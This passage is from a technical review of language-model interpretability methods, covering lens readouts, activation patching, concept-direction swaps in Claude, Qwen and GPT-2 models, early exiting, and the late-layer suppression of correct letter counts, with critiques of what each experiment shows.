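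This is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on incidental features at that layer, but weaker evidence that later layers use what the lens reads. With six layers left, the direct route could produce much of the agreement, because the lens and the model apply the same output matrix to states that share a large part of their content. The influences are also averages over many predictions, so they don't show whether the model needed any particular early word.

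In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether edits to the model's state affect the lens and the model's output in the same way. For example, an edit that doubles the probability of "dog" under the lens should also make "dog" more likely in the model's output. At each layer of Pythia-160M, they took the ten directions that most influenced the lens and replaced the state's components along them with those from a random other text, one position at a time. They then compared the changes in log probability under the lens with those in the model's output. Their measure, stimulus-response alignment, works like a correlation that gives the most weight to tokens the model originally predicted with high probability.

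Alignment was weaker in early layers than in later ones, and somewhat stronger for the tuned lens than for the plain lens at every layer. The lens is therefore a poorer guide to how an edit in an early layer will change the output. This matters for function words because they become readable in early layers. Removing whatever makes "the" rank first there might affect the output quite differently from how it affects the lens readout.

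### Moving a state into another question

Gupta and colleagues replaced a whole state instead of a few directions. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and stored the state at the position where the model produces its answer. They then ran the model on a multiple-choice question, substituted the stored state at the same layer, and recorded whether the model answered with a letter from A to D, a sentiment word or something else.

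When the researchers replaced the state in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, apparently because the remaining layers could recover the multiple-choice task from earlier text positions, which the patch had not changed. When they replaced it in a late layer, the model answered with a sentiment word.

The design guarantees part of this result. After the last layer, only the normalisation and the output matrix remain, so a patch there must produce the sentiment answer. Before the first layer, a patch changes nothing if the two prompts end in the same token. The answer therefore has to switch somewhere in between, so the informative findings are where it switches and how abruptly.

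Gupta and colleagues compared that point with a transition layer found using the tuned lens. For multiple choice, this was the first layer where the top four tokens were the four answer letters, and for sentiment, the first where the top two were "positive" and "negative". The lens predicted the switch well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. Because the patching doesn't use the lens, this agreement independently supports the finding that the valid options rise to the top well before the final layer.

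The two measures disagreed in Llama3-8B, where the lens placed the transition too late. Gupta and colleagues explain that "neutral" was often among the top two predictions on sentiment questions, although it wasn't an answer option. On multiple-choice questions, the top four often included only three of the answer letters, and sometimes one letter was in lower case. The model may have narrowed its answer to roughly the right options early, but the lens criterion required an exact match. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the mismatch. Testing a looser criterion, chosen in advance, on new models would show whether the explanation holds.

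The patch also transfers everything else in the state, including content that the lens doesn't show. The state may have carried a general representation of the sentiment task, which later layers used to produce "positive". Because the researchers counted types of answer, the result doesn't show when the model chose between "positive" and "negative". Patching between two multiple-choice questions with different answers would be more informative, since it would show from which layer onwards the output follows the transferred letter.

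### Injecting a settled state

Lioubashevski and colleagues tried to change the layer at which a predicted word settles without changing the word. They looked for two positions in the same text where GPT2-XL predicts the same next word but settles on it at very different layers. In one example, the model predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the".

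The researchers took the state after layer 25 at "wanted" and used it as the input to layer 26 at "the". "Artist" then settled at layer 26 instead of layer 40. They repeated the procedure for 200 pairs of positions from five news texts, using states from up to five layers before and after the source's saturation layer. Each state was injected into the layer after the one it came from. States from the saturation layer or later usually made the word settle at the injected layer, while states from earlier layers almost never did. The researchers found similar steps in an image classifier and in Whisper, a speech recognition model.

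They interpret the step as a switch. In their account, the state begins to carry a signal at the saturation layer, indicating that the model has determined the top word, and this signal causes later layers to keep that word fixed and work on the second-ranked one.

Persistence could explain most of the result without a switch. By definition, a state from the saturation layer already ranks "artist" first. Suppose "artist" leads the next word by 2 logits and the remaining layers never reduce that lead by more than 1.5. "Artist" will then stay first until the end, because the later layers add to the running sum without cancelling the lead. The choice of pairs makes this more likely, because the model was already going to predict "artist" at the receiving position.

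Persistence also explains why states from before the saturation layer rarely worked. In the state immediately before that layer, another word ranks first, so "artist" could settle at the injected layer only if that layer moved it to the top. A single layer did this in the source run but almost never in the receiving run, which suggests that this move depended on more than the state, perhaps on the information attention brought to that position. The switch account doesn't explain this difference either, since a layer that turns on the switch in one run should tend to do so in another, given the same state.

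We could separate the two accounts by injecting states in which "artist" ranks first only briefly before another word overtakes it. If such states also made "artist" settle at once, a high rank would be enough and no switch would be needed. We could also add just enough of the output vector of "artist" to an unsettled state to rank the word first. Lioubashevski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't concretely explain how the model keeps the word fixed. The top tokens also tend to settle in order in an untrained network.

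### Swapping one word for another

The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* are more precise, because they change only the part of the state associated with two chosen words. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers find how much of each word's Jacobian-lens direction the state contains and exchange the two amounts. If V is the matrix with the two directions as columns, and V⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which measures the amounts even when the directions overlap, then

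c = V⁺ · h

new state = h + V · ( c with its two entries exchanged − c )

If the two directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). The third number stays the same because both directions are zero in that position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced the direction of "spider" with that of "ant" at every text position, the model output "6". The direct route can't easily explain this, since adding the direction of "ant" should mainly raise the score of "ant". Some later layer must have used the animal to find the number of legs, unless the direction of "ant" already contained some of the direction of "6".

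The researchers swapped either the intermediate word or the answer over different ranges of layers. If swapping "spider" for "ant" worked only because it also swapped "8" for "6", the two swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

They also built a direction for each intermediate concept without the Jacobian lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a part built from 25 lens directions, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often each swap made the intended new answer rank first on questions that need two facts in sequence.

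| What the researchers swapped | Model | Prompts | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| Lens directions | Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Lens directions | Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| Lens directions | Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 60% |
| Lens part of the separate direction | Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 61% |
| Remainder of the separate direction | Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens components held at their original values | Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 6% |

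The remainder contains most of the variance but has less than half the effect of the lens part. Most of the remainder's effect disappears when the researchers prevent it from changing the lens components in later layers. So for these questions, the model mainly uses the part of the state that the lens can read.

A wider test used the same word in several kinds of question. If the model uses a general representation of France, replacing it with China's should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first after the swap in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. It was also more successful when the original word's direction was already strong in the state, so weak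 readings are less reliable evidence that later layers use a word.

Other swaps changed words that the model produces before the targeted word. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme had influenced the word before it, which the direct route wouldn't explain. In a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long". Wendler and colleagues had found English words in Llama-2's middle layers, but the lens couldn't show whether the model used them. The swap suggests that Claude does use the English direction. However, English and Chinese words with the same meaning may share part of their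 direction, in which case the swap could have changed the Chinese word directly.

Interventions at an earlier text position give clearer evidence that later layers use the word, because only attention can carry their effect to a later position. In one experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction of a word such as "lightning" to the model's hidden states at the user's message. In most trials, the model named the word when it reported the thought but not earlier in its reply, so later layers must have read the added word.

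### Results from another model

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping intermediate words worked for multilingual prompts and misspelled words. It had some effect on the two-fact questions, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed.

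Nanda suggests that the two-fact questions were too easy. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", the model could identify Frenchness and the request for a capital in parallel and add them, without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" for "China" would then directly change part of the answer. Nanda considers this unlikely in Claude because of the difference in depth between the two swaps, but the Qwen results don't rule it out. The experiments might have failed because of errors in the replication or because the model was less capable.

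Nanda also expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for reading. Editing along an approximate direction removes only part of a concept. A stronger edit removes more of it but also adds more of the error to the state. If swapping one word for another this way doesn't change the output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the word.

### Readable without being used

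The same paper includes cases in which a word is readable but has no detectable effect. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages, each in a language that the text didn't name. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the positions of the accompanying question. This changed the model's answer to "French" when the question was which language the passage was in, and from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence.

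The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the readout alone couldn't have shown which tasks depended on it. The swap didn't change the passage's own positions, so the model could still get the language from them when it continued the text. The experiment therefore shows that the model didn't need the readable word at the question's positions, but it may still use the word at other positions when it writes Spanish.

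A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model had to continue text with fixed line lengths, it broke lines at about the right column although no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have some information about length in both cases, but it was readable as a number only when the model was asked for the length directly.

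Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over ranges of layers that differed between tests. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-fact questions dropped almost to zero. At most positions in ordinary text, the model's next-word prediction changed much less. However, the researchers kept the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, because they wanted to study reasoning and not naming a word. This usually left the final word in place, so the smaller change doesn't show that ordinary predictions are independent of words that are readable earlier.

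Another of their experiments tests more directly whether later layers use the early word. In one task, the model needed a word's direction in earlier layers when it had to avoid mentioning the word, but only in late layers when it had to name it. At least in that task, the model didn't need the early readable word to produce the same word later.

### Why early exiting often repeats the readout

Gupta and colleagues support their comparison of function words and content words with the top-1 match rate, which they call early exiting, rather than with patching. The rate is higher for function words in early layers, and they present this as validation of the crossing layers.

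A match at layer 10 means that the final word has rank 1 at that layer. The first crossing is the first layer with a match. The match rate and the first crossing come from the same ranks, computed with the same lens from the same states, so the match rate doesn't provide independent evidence that the early word is real or that later layers use it.

An early exit needs a rule for when to stop. Lioubashevski and colleagues tested one with GPT2-XL on 100 news texts. Their rule stops at the layer where their classifier detects that the model has finished determining the top word, and takes the prediction there. They compared it with a rule that stops when the top word is far enough ahead of the second, and another that stops when consecutive states are similar enough. For each rule, they reported the setting that most accurately predicted the actual next word.

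| Exit rule | Next-word accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 35.9% | 1.126 |
| Similarity of consecutive states | 37.5% | 1.003 |
| Classifier for a settled top word | 40.0% | 1.185 |

A speed-up of 1.185 means using about 84% of the layers, or roughly 40 of GPT2-XL's 48. The similarity rule skipped almost no layers, so its accuracy should be close to the full model's, and the classifier doesn't seem to have lost accuracy by stopping earlier. The speed-ups are based on layer counts, not measured running times. The researchers still computed the states for the skipped layers so that later text positions could use them as normal. They cite earlier work that found little harm in copying states forward instead.

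The early-exit test scores the word at the exit against the actual text, so its result is useful for saving computation. But it has little bearing on words that become readable at layer 5, since on average the exit comes near the end of the model. A successful exit also shows only that the remaining layers weren't needed to find the top word. If they had run, they might have used that word, ignored it or computed it again.

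### Correct answers that later layers suppress

Tracing the final word back through the layers misses words that become likely in earlier layers but are then overtaken. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in letter counting, a task that language models do badly. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They tested base and chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts whose correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

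The models nevertheless held information about the right count. Linear probes could recover it from early and middle layers when tested on words that weren't in the probes' training data. Since a probe can find information that the model never uses, the researchers also ran activation patching. They paired prompts that differed in the word or letter, such as one about the letter "a" in "apple" and one about "a" in "ada". They then copied one component's output from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second.

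Their score, Δ, is the logit of the first prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the two leading wrong answers. They measured the effect of each component as

restoration = (Δ patched − Δ second prompt) / (Δ first prompt − Δ second prompt)

A positive value means the component favours the correct count. If Δ is 2 for the first prompt, −1 for the second and −1.6 after the patch, the restoration is −0.6 / 3 = −0.2, so the component works against the correct count. Datta and colleagues found such negative effects mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers, and sometimes in attention heads of the last layer. They conclude that the models often compute the correct count internally and then suppress it.

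The patching results support the claim that late components can lower a correct answer's score, but it is less certain that this explains the models' mistakes. The researchers used only pairs in which the first prompt's correct count already scored above the average of its rivals, so the sample favours cases where the model was doing relatively well. A late block might also lower whichever answer is leading, which would limit overconfidence and produce a negative restoration that isn't specific to counting. Running the same test on easy questions would help distinguish these explanations.

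A fixed preference for some answers may also contribute to the suppression. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" most of the time, whatever the prompt. If late layers raise "1" in every text, they will push down a correct "2" or "3" without responding to the count. Subtracting each number's average score across prompts would show how much of the suppression remains.

Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer brings the model closer to the right answer. They fit better with Balogh's finding that the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small sometimes moves the correct word out of first place. Researchers who track only the word that ends up in first place would miss how other words compete with it.

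### Is there a layer where the model commits?

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue for a different departure from steady refinement. In their account, a model answering a multiple-choice question commits to its answer at the layer of steepest improvement in rank, which they call the hard decision layer. The accuracy of the option that the plain lens ranks first often jumps there too:

| Model and question set | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
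|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, everyday knowledge | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama, everyday knowledge | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite, everyday knowledge | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Llama, graduate-level questions | 23 | 29% | 41% | 32% |

The definition would return a layer even if the rank improved smoothly, because some step is always the largest. The evidence for a commitment is therefore the size of the jump. Qwen's jump is impressive. For Llama and Granite, accuracy on everyday questions rises by another 16 or 17 points after the jump, which means many answers can't have been final at that layer. On the graduate-level questions, Llama's accuracy falls after the jump, though with only 100 questions per set, a difference of nine points may be partly chance.

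The jump also stayed at the same layer when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained Qwen and Llama further on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per set, and when they offered three or five options instead of four. They take this as a sign that the layer is intrinsic to the model. But the jump was sharper when the options were labeled with letters or ordinary numerals than with Roman numerals. Since the labels don't change which answer is correct, the jump may partly reflect when the model converts an answer it has already chosen into the matching label.

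These checks change the questions and the training but still rely on the lens for measurement. A model could have chosen its answer at layer 20, stored it in a direction that the output matrix doesn't read, and turned it into a letter at layer 25. To test this, a researcher could copy the state at the answer position from a question where Qwen chooses B into one where it chooses D, one layer at a time. If the output switches to B only when the state is copied at layer 25, the model probably makes its choice there. If the output already switches at layer 20, layer 25 is only where the choice becomes readable.
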